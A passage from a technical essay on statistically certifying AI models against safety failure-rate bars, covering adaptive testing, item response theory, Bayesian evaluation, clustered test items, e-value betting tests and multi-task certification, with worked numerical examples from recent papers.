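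This evidence is preliminary because there were only 16 runs for each kind of model, too few to tell 95% coverage (the share of runs in which the interval contains the true value) from 90%. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that their implementation, which checks a grid of possible averages, is not in general a valid confidence sequence. That matters less for certification, since a developer with one bar plays the game only against that bar and needs no grid. For now, a developer with good predictions should probably use them to correct the scores and keep choosing the questions at random.

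### From the best model to a fixed bar

Tolochinsky and colleagues choose questions at random, without replacement, and adapt only which model they test next. Their method, PULSE, repeatedly tests the model whose estimated score plus a bonus for having had few tests is highest. The estimate combines the real scores on questions already asked, the predicted scores on the rest, and a correction from the newest question.

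PULSE also multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 (ignoring them) and 1 (using them in full), which it sets from earlier results. At the best weight, the variance of a new estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without the predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true scores on the unasked items.

The researchers tested PULSE on the recorded scores of about 4,400 models on six benchmarks, training on the older half of the models and searching for the best among the newer half. To find the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than the same search without predictions. Using the predictions without correcting them did worse than using no predictions, on both groups of benchmarks and at every budget.

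Savings may not be that large when testing against a safety bar, because rare failures are hard to predict. In the example with the risky tenth, the developer knows every item's exact failure probability, but ρ² is still only 0.18, so the variance falls by 18%.

A developer who wants to certify models with PULSE would also have to change the test, because PULSE's confidence interval is not anytime-valid and assumes a known limit on the variance. A betting test avoids both problems. Given all earlier results, the expected value of each new estimate is the model's true score on the benchmark, so the estimate can go straight into the betting formula. The correction is also multiplied by the share of items not yet asked, so it varies less as testing goes on and the developer can safely make larger bets.

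PULSE's search for the best model would also have to change. It uses its whole budget and then selects the model with the highest estimate, but a developer with a fixed bar can stop testing each model as soon as it is certified.

### Adaptive safety tests based on item response theory

The correction term protects a certificate from bad predictions. Several methods that save far more tests lack this protection, and their conclusions are valid only if their statistical models are correct.

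Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a safe response is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An item with high discrimination sharply separates safer models from less safe ones. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fit this formula to the results of earlier models on six safety benchmarks. They then test a new model on the item with the largest a²P(1 − P), the one expected to be most informative about the model's ability. After each response, they update θ and choose the next item the same way.

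The target was to rank ten held-out models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of at least 0.9. On AIR-Bench 2024, the adaptive method reached it with 6 of the 5,694 items. On three other benchmarks, the method cut the number of items by 80% to 95%. It gave no advantage on HarmBench, where 17 randomly chosen items did as well. On SafetyBench, random choice reached the target with about 556 items, while the adaptive method still fell short after 3,000.

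Six items are enough to rank models but too few to certify one against a 5% bar. Six harmless responses give a p-value of 0.74, so nearly all the evidence for a certificate would have to come from the formula. The developer would estimate θ, use it to predict the new model's response to every item, and average the predictions. Suppose the new model resembles its predecessors but fails every item in one category, which makes up 8% of the benchmark. If the earlier models all handled that category safely, its items would have looked uninformative, and the developer might never test the new model on any of them. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, and that a model can resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it reads).

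The developer can't simply add the correction term, because it divides by each item's chance of being asked, and always asking the most informative item makes that chance zero for all the others. But item response theory can still supply the predictions for a valid test if the developer chooses the items at random.

### Sequential Bayesian evaluation

A model may also respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate a separate pass rate for each prompt, where a pass means a refusal, a completed task or a correct answer, depending on the benchmark. They start with an independent prior for each prompt and update it after every response. The developer can then apply the bar to individual prompts, for example by counting how many have a pass rate above 90%. At each step the developer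 tests the prompt whose next response should most reduce the uncertainty about that count.

This reveals problems that don't show in an average. On GAIA, a test of web research, GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in a single run, but the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was 6. Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that JailbreakBench contains at least one harmful request that GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, refused less than 2% of the time, so an attacker who found it would almost always succeed.

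Choosing prompts adaptively saved 43% to 44% of the responses on two agent benchmarks and more than half on MT-Bench, which compares two chatbots' answers. It had no clear benefit on JailbreakBench at a threshold of 95%, because nearly all the prompts had similar refusal rates and needed many responses each. At thresholds of 80% or less, it saved 54% to 84%. In another experiment with graded scores, 90% intervals contained the true value in 98% to 100% of runs, so they were wider than necessary.

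That coverage depends on how well the priors fit. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts and earlier versions of a candidate failed 2% of the time, so the developer gives each prompt a prior worth 50 imaginary responses with one failure. The new version fails 8% of the time on every prompt, so 10 responses to each prompt produce about 80 failures in 1,000. The priors add up to 5,000 imaginary responses with 100 failures, so the posterior average is 180/6,000, or 3%, with a 95% upper limit of about 3.4%. The developer would almost always certify this candidate against a 5% bar, although 80 failures in 1,000 responses are strong evidence that it fails to meet it.

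The prior for any one prompt looks modest, but treating the prompts as independent is a problem because a change in training can raise the failure rate on all of them at once. A hierarchical model, which estimates a common failure rate from all the prompts together, would largely avoid this problem. Kher and colleagues list it as future work.

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) uses a Bayesian model to decide when to stop looking for a better configuration. The stopping rule weighs the likely improvement against the cost of more tests, and typically ends the search after 1% to 10% of the cost of testing everything. The theory assumes that average scores follow a normal distribution and that each configuration finishes the benchmark before the developer can choose it. The rule doesn't limit the probability of choosing a configuration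 that misses a fixed bar.

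## When a candidate's test results are not independent

Fifty harmless answers about fifty documents are good evidence that a candidate is safe, but the evidence is much weaker if all fifty answers are about one document, because whatever made the first answer harmless probably made the others harmless too. A developer who bets on every answer separately gets the same e-value in both cases.

### Where dependence comes from

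Many benchmarks include several questions about the same material. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls these groups of related questions clusters.

Other benchmarks generate their items from templates. GSM-Symbolic contains many versions of each grade-school maths question. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a small maths model on it and found that the template explained about three quarters of the variance in the scores, so a second version of a question adds little information. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and scores on questions from the same rule are even more alike.

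Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful response. That gives the failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the failure rate across all 1,640 responses from a count of prompts. About half the responses to one of the four prompts were bad, so responses to the same prompt weren't independent.

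Red-teaming can produce very large clusters. If an expert sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last response, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed.

The grader or the test environment can make the results of otherwise unrelated items dependent. If a judge model crashes for an hour and the software records "harmless" by default, every response graded in that hour passes. Asking the same judge to rate an answer repeatedly adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

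### What the betting test requires

The running example's bet on a 2% failure rate multiplies the evidence by about 1.032 after a harmless response and by 0.4 after a failure. Let q be the probability that the next item is a failure, given all the results so far. The expected factor is

(1 − q) × 1.032 + q × 0.4 = 1.032 − 0.632q,

which is at most 1 when q is at least 5%. The evidence is therefore an e-process under the same condition as in adaptive testing: a candidate that misses the bar has at least a 5% chance of failing each new item, given all earlier results.

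Results can satisfy this condition without being independent. Suppose an agent keeps a memory between tasks, and each failure raises its failure probability q from 5% to 20% for a while. Its results depend on each other, but q never falls below 5%, so the guarantee holds.

Independent results can also violate the condition. Suppose a benchmark lists 100 easy items, which a candidate never fails, followed by 100 hard ones, which it fails 10% of the time. The candidate's overall failure rate is 5%, so it misses the bar, but a developer who runs the items in that order will always certify it at item 97. Running the items in random order prevents this.

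Clustered test items cause a similar problem. Suppose each passage has five questions, and a candidate gets all five right if it understood the passage and all five wrong if it didn't. If the candidate's failure rate is exactly 5%, q is 5% for the first question on each passage. After a correct first answer, q is zero for the other four, so the developer wins four bets without risk.

### Twenty clean clusters

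Each cluster multiplies the evidence for this candidate by an average of

0.95 × 1.032⁵ + 0.05 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 1.11

instead of at most 1. After 20 clusters, the expected value of the evidence is about 8.

If no items fail, the developer certifies a candidate after 97 items, during the 20th cluster. A candidate with a failure rate of exactly 5% gets through 20 clusters without a failure with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, but the developer promised a false certification probability of at most 5%. If testing continues without limit, candidates that fail a cluster early can still recover, and the chance of a false certification rises to about 54%.

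Betting five times on one outcome raises the evidence from a single bet to the fifth power, so the inflated evidence reaches 20 when the evidence from single bets reaches only 20^(1/5), or 1.82. With clusters of m identical items, the probability of a false certification can be as high as α^(1/m). For α = 0.05, this maximum is 22% for pairs, the same as for the two teams that unknowingly shared their items, and 55% for groups of five. A stricter error level helps little, since at α = 0.01 the maximum for groups of five is still 40%.

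Making one bet per cluster restores the guarantee if the developer draws clusters independently, because each new cluster then has a 5% probability of failure whatever happened in the others. Certification then takes 97 clusters with no failures. Asking all five questions on each passage requires 485 items, but when the outcomes within a passage are identical, one question per passage is enough, which reduces the total to 97.

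Outcomes within a cluster are usually similar but not identical, so the developer can treat the cluster's average as a single partial score in the betting test from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. This is valid for any dependence within the cluster, but it uses many items. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% and the five outcomes in each cluster are unrelated. Even with a well-chosen bet, certification takes about 105 clusters on average, or more than 520 items. With one question per cluster, it takes 247 clusters and 247 items. The extra questions contribute little because the developer must keep the bet small enough to allow for all five failing together. Asking every question therefore makes sense when passages are scarce, but asking one per passage is better when responses are expensive.

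*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand price charts, applies the same principle. Its items are pairs of charts, and pairs from the same asset and date are dependent. The released code can compute evidence pair by pair, which is useful for budgeting, but only the e-values for whole episodes are valid.

### Which designs keep the guarantee

| How the developer tests | What each bet is on | Does the guarantee hold? |
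|---|---|---|
| Draws single items at random from a large pool | Each item | Yes, for that pool |
| Draws passages at random and asks every question | Each question | No |
| Draws passages at random and asks every question | The passage's average score | Yes |
| Draws passages at random and asks one random question on each | Each question | Yes |
| Draws prompts at random and samples several responses to each | Each response | No |
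| Draws prompts at random and samples several responses to each | The prompt's average score | Yes |
| Runs a benchmark in its published order | Each item | No |

The condition holds in the first row even if the pool is full of clusters, because a developer who draws items one at a time from the whole pool has the same chance of hitting a failure on every draw. But the resulting certificate covers only that pool. If the 2,500 items of MGSM are meant to represent all maths problems, they contain only 250 independent problems, and the certificate doesn't extend to new ones. To certify a model on new problems, the developer has to bet on whole problems rather than individual items.

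When clusters differ in size, the average over clusters can differ from the average over items. Suppose a pool has 90 single items that a candidate always handles safely and one cluster of ten that it always fails. The candidate fails 10% of the items but only 1.1% of the clusters. A developer who draws clusters with equal probability would almost always certify the candidate, although it fails twice as many items as the bar allows. The developer can fix this by drawing each cluster with probability proportional to its size.

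### Clustered standard errors and effective sample size

Most evaluators report a score with a standard error instead of running a betting test. The ordinary standard error assumes independent items. Miller recommends replacing it with a clustered standard error,

√[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄)],

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster, with scores s and s′. If items in a cluster tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. The formula requires independent draws of clusters but makes no assumption about the pattern of dependence within them.

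The design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965, gives a simpler approximation. Let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same cluster, which is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If each of m scores has variance σ², their sum has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². This is the variance for independent scores, mσ², multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

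The effective sample size is the number of items divided by this design effect. If the developer's 200 items come in 40 clusters of five with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the effective sample size is 200/3, or about 67.

Miller compared the two standard errors using Anthropic's models. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

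| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, another reading test, but its effective sample size is about a third as large. *DiagnosticIQ* is a more extreme case. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, so the design effect was about 40 and several thousand questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for the design effect increased the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

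A small ρ can still matter if clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but it nearly doubled the variance.

When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average size as a reasonable approximation for m. The average is too low if a few large clusters hold many of the items. In the pool with one cluster of ten, the average size is 1.1, although a tenth of the items share a cluster with nine others.

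The design effect describes the variance of an average, but a certificate depends on the probability of seeing few or no failures. Kaur therefore warns against using the effective sample size in an exact binomial calculation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution. With a 5% average failure rate, clusters of five and ρ = 0.5, this model gives a 25% chance of no failures in 60 items, compared with 4.6% if the items were independent. A fixed-size test at the 0.05 level would need 130 clean items. Multiplying the 59 needed under independence by the design effect gives 177, which is stricter than necessary here. Unlike a cluster-level bet, however, the beta-binomial calculation depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

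### Where normal approximations fail

Evaluators usually get from a standard error to a verdict by using the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items, for models whose true accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often. For independent pass/fail items, they recommend Wilson's interval, which works better in small samples, or a simple Bayesian interval.

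The error is larger near a strict bar. In the running example, a candidate with 6 failures in 200 items doesn't pass the exact test, but the normal approximation gives it a one-sided 95% upper limit of 4.98%, just below the 5% bar. A developer who relied on the approximation would certify a candidate with a true failure rate of 5% about 12% of the time.

The approximation fails when a candidate has passed every item. The scores are then all the same, so the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0% failures, whether the candidate has passed three items or three hundred. The clustered standard error is also zero, because every score equals the average, so using it doesn't widen the interval for the developer with 20 clean clusters of five.

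Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions. In small samples, intervals from Miller's formula contained the true value too rarely, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. This is limited evidence for the Bayesian method, because the simulation drew its data from the same model and priors that the method assumed, and a Bayesian interval then has the right coverage on average by construction. In further simulations with other distributions of accuracy, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation, which is a low standard for a safety certificate.

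The number of clusters matters as well as the number of items. Qiu drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems in different ways and checked how often a 95% interval contained the model's score on the whole pool. The ordinary interval contained it 99% of the time with one problem from each of 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with ten problems from each of ten templates. Resampling whole templates, as Chandrahas (2026) does in *evalci*, a software library for evaluators, raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, intervals made by resampling whole repositories contained the score 53% of the time when the 40 tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ.

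Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten problems each, this multiplies the width by about 2.8 and raises coverage to 93%. The remedy assumes that the new candidate has about the same ρ as the earlier models. Among 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so a typical value could be far from the true one for any given system. The remedy also gave only 76% coverage for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, which is worrying because that score resembles a safety test with repeated attacks.

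These intervals also have versions for repeated looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops an e-process that grows with the number of clusters instead of the number of items. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) uses the result for surveys in which each respondent gives several answers. The researcher computes the usual clustered standard error and multiplies it by a larger factor, tuned in advance to an expected number of clusters. The guarantee is only approximate and improves as clusters accumulate. The standard error is still zero when no failures have been observed, so the cluster-level bet is safer for rare failures.

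### When the clusters are unknown

A developer may suspect that some test items are related without knowing which ones. If the bar applies only to the existing pool of items, drawing individual items at random solves the problem without identifying the related ones. For a claim that extends beyond that pool, the developer has to find some way to group related items.

The simplest way to group items is by a coarse label, such as the source document or the author of a set of prompts. Groups that are too large require more test items but keep the guarantee, provided the developer draws the groups independently, while groups that are too small can break it. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates, but they come from only 100 original questions at up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu first separated pilot data from test data by template within each level, then found that most of the pilot's original questions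 also appeared in the test data. Splitting by original question removed the overlap.

If the developer knows only that no cluster has more than five items, requiring evidence of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, instead of 20 keeps the probability of a false certification to at most 5%. For a candidate that misses the bar, the fifth root of a cluster's evidence has an expected value of at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary average. A clean candidate needs 482 items, about as many as in 97 whole clusters. The method assumes that whole clusters are drawn independently. It also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, because the developer can't see where a cluster ends and so can't safely stop between items.

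Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, look for clusters in the text of the prompts. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compute the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and close to 1 for strongly clustered ones. The 15 benchmarks and subsets they examined scored from 0.61, for the copyright prompts in HarmBench, to 0.90, for the world history questions in MMLU. This shows that the prompts resemble each other, though a model that fails one prompt won't necessarily fail similar ones.

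To correct the scores, Llewellyn and colleagues treat the number of clusters as unknown. For each possible number, an algorithm clusters the most similar prompts, and a statistical model gives every prompt in a cluster the same success probability, with a uniform prior. Cluster counts that fit the results better get more weight. The overall score is the average over clusters, each counted equally. They tested this on four sets of attacks, with 36 to 64 prompts each, against two small language models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The statistical model predicted held-out results better than models without clusters, with errors 4% to 73% smaller.

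For certification, the method has three drawbacks. First, weighting clusters equally changes what the developer is measuring. In one set of attacks on the model Mamba-2.8B, the plain success rate was 31%, but the average over clusters was about 26%. Second, the interval covers uncertainty about the clusters in the benchmark, but not about how they were chosen from a wider population. In the same example, it was narrower than the ordinary interval (24% to 28% instead of 22% to 40%), although the method found fewer independent prompts. Third, the uniform prior raises estimates of rare failure rates. A prompt in a cluster of its own with 25 harmless responses gets an estimated failure rate of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is uncomfortably close to a 5% bar for a candidate that has never failed.

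A developer with labelled clusters can fit a mixed model, which estimates how much clusters vary. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that the model agrees with Miller's formula if all clusters have the same internal correlation. If the two disagree, that suggests results are more strongly correlated within some clusters than within others. Mandujano Reyes also found that mixed-model software can estimate the variation between clusters as zero when clustering is weak and scores are pass/fail, so a zero estimate doesn't prove that results are independent.

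None of these groupings helps if one fault affects the whole test. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) considers the case where all items form one cluster. The effective sample size then cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many items the developer adds. With ρ = 0.02, the limit is 50, fewer than the 59 independent items a fixed test needs. The developer can get more information only by repeating the test with a different judge or a newly built environment. Including some responses already known to be harmful would also help, because a judge that passes them is probably broken.

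## Bars on several tasks whose scores are correlated

A developer may test a candidate on ten tasks, such as refusing to help with fraud and protecting private information, and require a failure rate below 5%. "The candidate meets the bar" can then mean that its average failure rate over the ten tasks is below 5%, that its rate is below 5% on every one of them, or that its rate would also be below 5% on similar untested tasks. The table gives the smallest number of items, all answered harmlessly, that supports each claim at an error level of 0.05.

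| Claim | How the developer tests | Clean items needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average over the ten tasks is below 5% | Picks one of the ten tasks at random for each item | 59 |
| Each of the ten tasks is below 5% | Runs 59 items on every task | 590 |
| Fewer than 5% of all similar tasks miss the bar | Draws 62 tasks at random and runs 59 items on each | 3,658 |

### A good average can hide a failing task

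For *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras wrote safety policies for ten domains, such as misinformation and self-harm, and generated 25 adversarial prompts for each. An automatic grader marked the models' responses as safe or unsafe. After Contreras dropped 24 prompts that the grader had judged inconsistently, 20 to 25 remained in each domain. The table shows four of the models, all tested in May and June 2025.

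| Model | Average safety score | Median domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 97.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 98.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 85.3% | 40.9% |
| Grok 3 | 68.7% | 74.4% | 40.9% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best average of the 20 models, but it gave safe responses to only 10 of the 22 prompts about privacy and impersonation. Grok 3 ranked thirteenth by average but tied for second by score in its worst domain, one safe response behind Claude Haiku 3.5.

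No model scored above 45.5% on privacy and impersonation, so none came close to meeting a 5% bar in every domain. This is partly because Contreras uses a strict policy that counts impersonating a public figure as a violation, while acknowledging that developers may see such impersonation as creative or satirical.

The study was also too small to certify any model in a single domain, since even 25 clean responses give a p-value of 0.28. The grader, which Contreras's company makes, agreed with a human rater on 93% of 226 responses, but the published error rates imply that it marked about 6% of the safe ones as unsafe. A model that never broke a policy could therefore appear to miss a 5% bar.

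An average can hide a failing task even when the measurements are perfect. A candidate that fails 1% of the time on nine tasks and 40% on the tenth has an average of 4.9%, which meets the 5% bar. The average alone can rule out a failing task only if it is below 0.5%, because one task at 5% and nine at zero average 0.5%. Certifying an average below 0.5% takes 598 items with no failures, about as many as testing the ten tasks separately.

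Averaging scores across benchmarks can also count one behaviour twice or cancel it out. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, ranked the models very similarly. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and its scores were negatively correlated with those of the other two. A model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses almost nothing could therefore have similar averages.

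### Certifying every listed task

To show that a candidate meets the bar on all ten tasks, the developer starts from the null hypothesis that it misses the bar on at least one. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proposed testing each requirement separately at level α and accepting the product only if it passes every test. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage and flammability. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

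A rule that certifies a candidate only if it passes a 5% test on every task needs no correction for the number of tasks. Suppose the candidate misses the bar on privacy. It passes the privacy test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass nine other tests as well cannot raise its chance of being certified above that. The same argument holds for any task and any dependence between the results. This is useful for Berger's nine measurements, because some are counts and others are continuous, some are probably correlated, and a realistic joint model would be very hard to specify.

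The twenty candidates needed a correction because each could receive its own false certificate. Here the model receives a single certificate, and only if it clears the bar on all ten tasks, so no correction is needed. If the developer publishes a separate verdict for each task, such as "certified on seven of ten", the correction is needed again because each of those seven claims could be false.

The error level can't be relaxed even though a candidate must pass all ten tests. The chance of a false certificate is highest, at very close to 5%, when the candidate is exactly at the bar on one task and nearly perfect on the rest. Berger also uses a theorem by Lehmann to show that, under further conditions, this test is the most powerful of those in which better results never turn a pass into a fail.

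The same rule works with e-processes. The developer runs one for each task and certifies the candidate once all ten have reached 20, even if they did so at different times. With several candidates, the developer can use each candidate's smallest e-value as its overall evidence. This is never larger than the e-value on a task where the candidate misses the bar, so it is a valid e-value and can go into e-Holm or e-BH. Under the Bonferroni limit for twenty candidates, the e-process for every task must reach 400, which takes 193 clean items per task, or 1,930 per candidate.

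A developer should usually begin with the task the candidate is most likely to fail, since failing one task is enough to refuse the certificate. With bets on a 2% failure rate, the evidence first falls below Wald's lower limit of 1/20 at the fourth failure, if failures come quickly. A candidate that fails 54.5% of the privacy items, as Claude Haiku 3.5 did, reaches its fourth failure after about seven items, and the developer can then skip the other nine tasks.

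### How correlation affects power

Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of the ten tests. If the outcomes are independent, it passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that it passes either all ten or none, the probability is 90%. Correlation can therefore greatly change the chance of a deserved certificate, though it doesn't raise the chance of a false one above 5%.

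Which figure is more accurate depends on where the 10% chance of failing comes from. If it comes from the random draw of test items, and each task has its own items, the outcomes are independent. The outcomes are positively correlated if it comes from uncertainty about the candidate's quality and good candidates tend to be good at every task.

For a candidate with a known failure rate, independence between tasks can lower the chance of passing all of them. With 200 items per task, a candidate with a true failure rate of 1% passes the fixed test about 95% of the time on one task, but only 59% of the time on all ten. At a true rate of 2%, those figures are 63% and 1%. The developer would need 234 items per task, or 2,340 in total, to give the 1% candidate a 90% chance of passing all ten.

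The sequential test avoids this loss if the developer is willing to keep testing. When the bets are set for a 2% failure rate, a candidate with a true rate of 1% eventually passes every task, needing an average of about 139 items per task, or 1,390 in total. The developer has to plan for some tasks to take much longer than average, but an unlucky start on one task no longer prevents certification.

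### Why evidence from different tasks doesn't multiply

Even when ten tasks are independent, multiplying modest evidence from each into one large number tests the wrong claim, because the product is evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate misses the bar on every task. If nine tasks have evidence of 20 and the tenth has 0.01, the product is about 5 billion, although the results on the tenth task look bad.

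When the tasks share documents, the product isn't valid evidence even against that weaker hypothesis, because the developer is again betting several times on one outcome. Suppose each round asks one question from each of the ten tasks about a single document, and a candidate with a failure rate of exactly 5% fails either all ten questions or none. This candidate has a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without a failure, which would take the product past 20. Those rounds contain only ten separate outcomes, which justify a value of only 1.36, the same value that averaging the tasks' evidence gives.

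This problem comes from tasks sharing documents, a judge or a test environment. A correlation between tasks across many models doesn't cause it by itself. Models that refuse fraud requests may usually protect private data too, but if the developer draws separate random items for each task, one candidate's results on the two tasks are still independent. When a round's items share a document, a developer who wants to certify the average can bet on the round's average score, as with any cluster.

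### Tasks that nobody has tested

For a claim about unseen tasks, the sample size is the number of tasks tested. Suppose the developer draws ten tasks at random from a large family and the candidate meets the bar on all ten. If the candidate would miss the bar on a share s of the family, the probability of ten passes is (1 − s)¹⁰. This falls to 0.05 at s = 26%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the candidate would miss the bar on at most 26% of the family. Running thousands more items on the same ten tasks doesn't improve this limit, for the same reason that the design effect limits how much precision larger clusters can add.

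The verdict on each task may also be wrong. If a task on which the candidate misses the bar still has a 5% chance of passing its own test, the limit rises from 26% to 27%, and a limit of 5% takes 62 tasks instead of 59.

Contreras chose the ten domains deliberately, so the results don't support a probability statement about an eleventh. Even if the domains had been a random sample, the average of 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, because its scores varied widely between domains. Contreras compared the models by treating each domain as one observation. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly, although the best and worst averages were 34 points apart.

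Drawing tasks at random requires a set of tasks to draw from. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that generates prompts with distracting passages and synonyms. The paper's certificates bound the probability that a model correctly answers a random prompt from this program. Nobody has seen most of these prompts before, but the guarantee covers only prompts the program can generate.

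### Predicting unseen tasks from a few abilities

Sixty-two random tasks are more than most developers can run. If a few abilities determine the scores on all tasks, a handful of well-chosen tasks might be enough. *Certifiable Evaluation*, a workshop paper by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, builds certificates on this assumption. It describes each model by its level of each ability and each task by how much it demands of each ability. A model's score on a task is the sum, over all the abilities, of level times demand, plus random noise. A model with abilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would score about 0.58 on a task with demands of 0.2 and 0.8.

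If scores depend on r abilities, a table of all models' scores on all tasks has rank r, apart from the noise, so this is a low-rank model. Once the developer knows the tasks' demands, they can estimate the candidate's abilities from its scores on a few tasks and use them to predict its score on any other task. The certificate is an interval around that prediction.

Karuturi and colleagues prove that when scores depend on r abilities, testing fewer than r tasks can't give a useful certificate for untested tasks. For example, if there are three abilities and the developer tests two tasks, two models can have identical scores on both and very different scores on a third.

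Adding tasks doesn't help much if they all demand nearly the same ability. Suppose one task demands only refusal, and another demands refusal plus one tenth as much truthfulness. The developer has to estimate truthfulness as ten times the difference between the two scores, so typical errors of one point in each score become an error of about 14 points in truthfulness. In Karuturi and colleagues' formula, the width of the interval is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the tested tasks' demands, which measures how well those tasks cover the least-covered ability. They therefore choose tasks that cover all the abilities. On the scores of 157 models on 86 tasks, they found an effective rank of 8. Their choice of tasks halved the width of the intervals compared with a random choice, and the intervals' coverage was within 0.8 percentage points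 of the intended 95%.

That accuracy is impressive for so few tasks, but it's a weak basis for a safety certificate. An average coverage of 95% over 86 tasks allows about four misses per model, and those could all be on unusual tasks. The developer also has to learn each task's demands, normally from the scores of earlier models, and a task that no model has taken has no such scores.

Safety tasks seem to involve several abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three explained 77% of the variation between models, and they interpret these as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was 0.01, so a developer who tested only refusals would learn almost nothing about truthfulness. A benchmark's subject also isn't a reliable guide to which ability it measures. For example, Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models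 should refuse, fell in the same group as TruthfulQA.

The remaining 23% of the variation is also a problem because, as with item response theory, a candidate can depart from earlier models' pattern on something the developer never tests. If a change in training has damaged only its handling of private data, and none of the tested tasks depends on that, the scores on those tasks look normal and the developer certifies the candidate. The probability of a false certificate for such a candidate can be close to 100%.

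*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) proposes a way to look for such departures among HarmBench tasks that models have already taken. It compares groups of models with the same estimated ability. If a task measures only the tendency to refuse harmful requests, these groups should be equally likely to pass it. A difference between them means the task also depends on something else. A developer can safely use the low-rank model to decide which tasks to test first, as long as it bases the certificate on the test results.

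### When finite tests can certify a family of tasks

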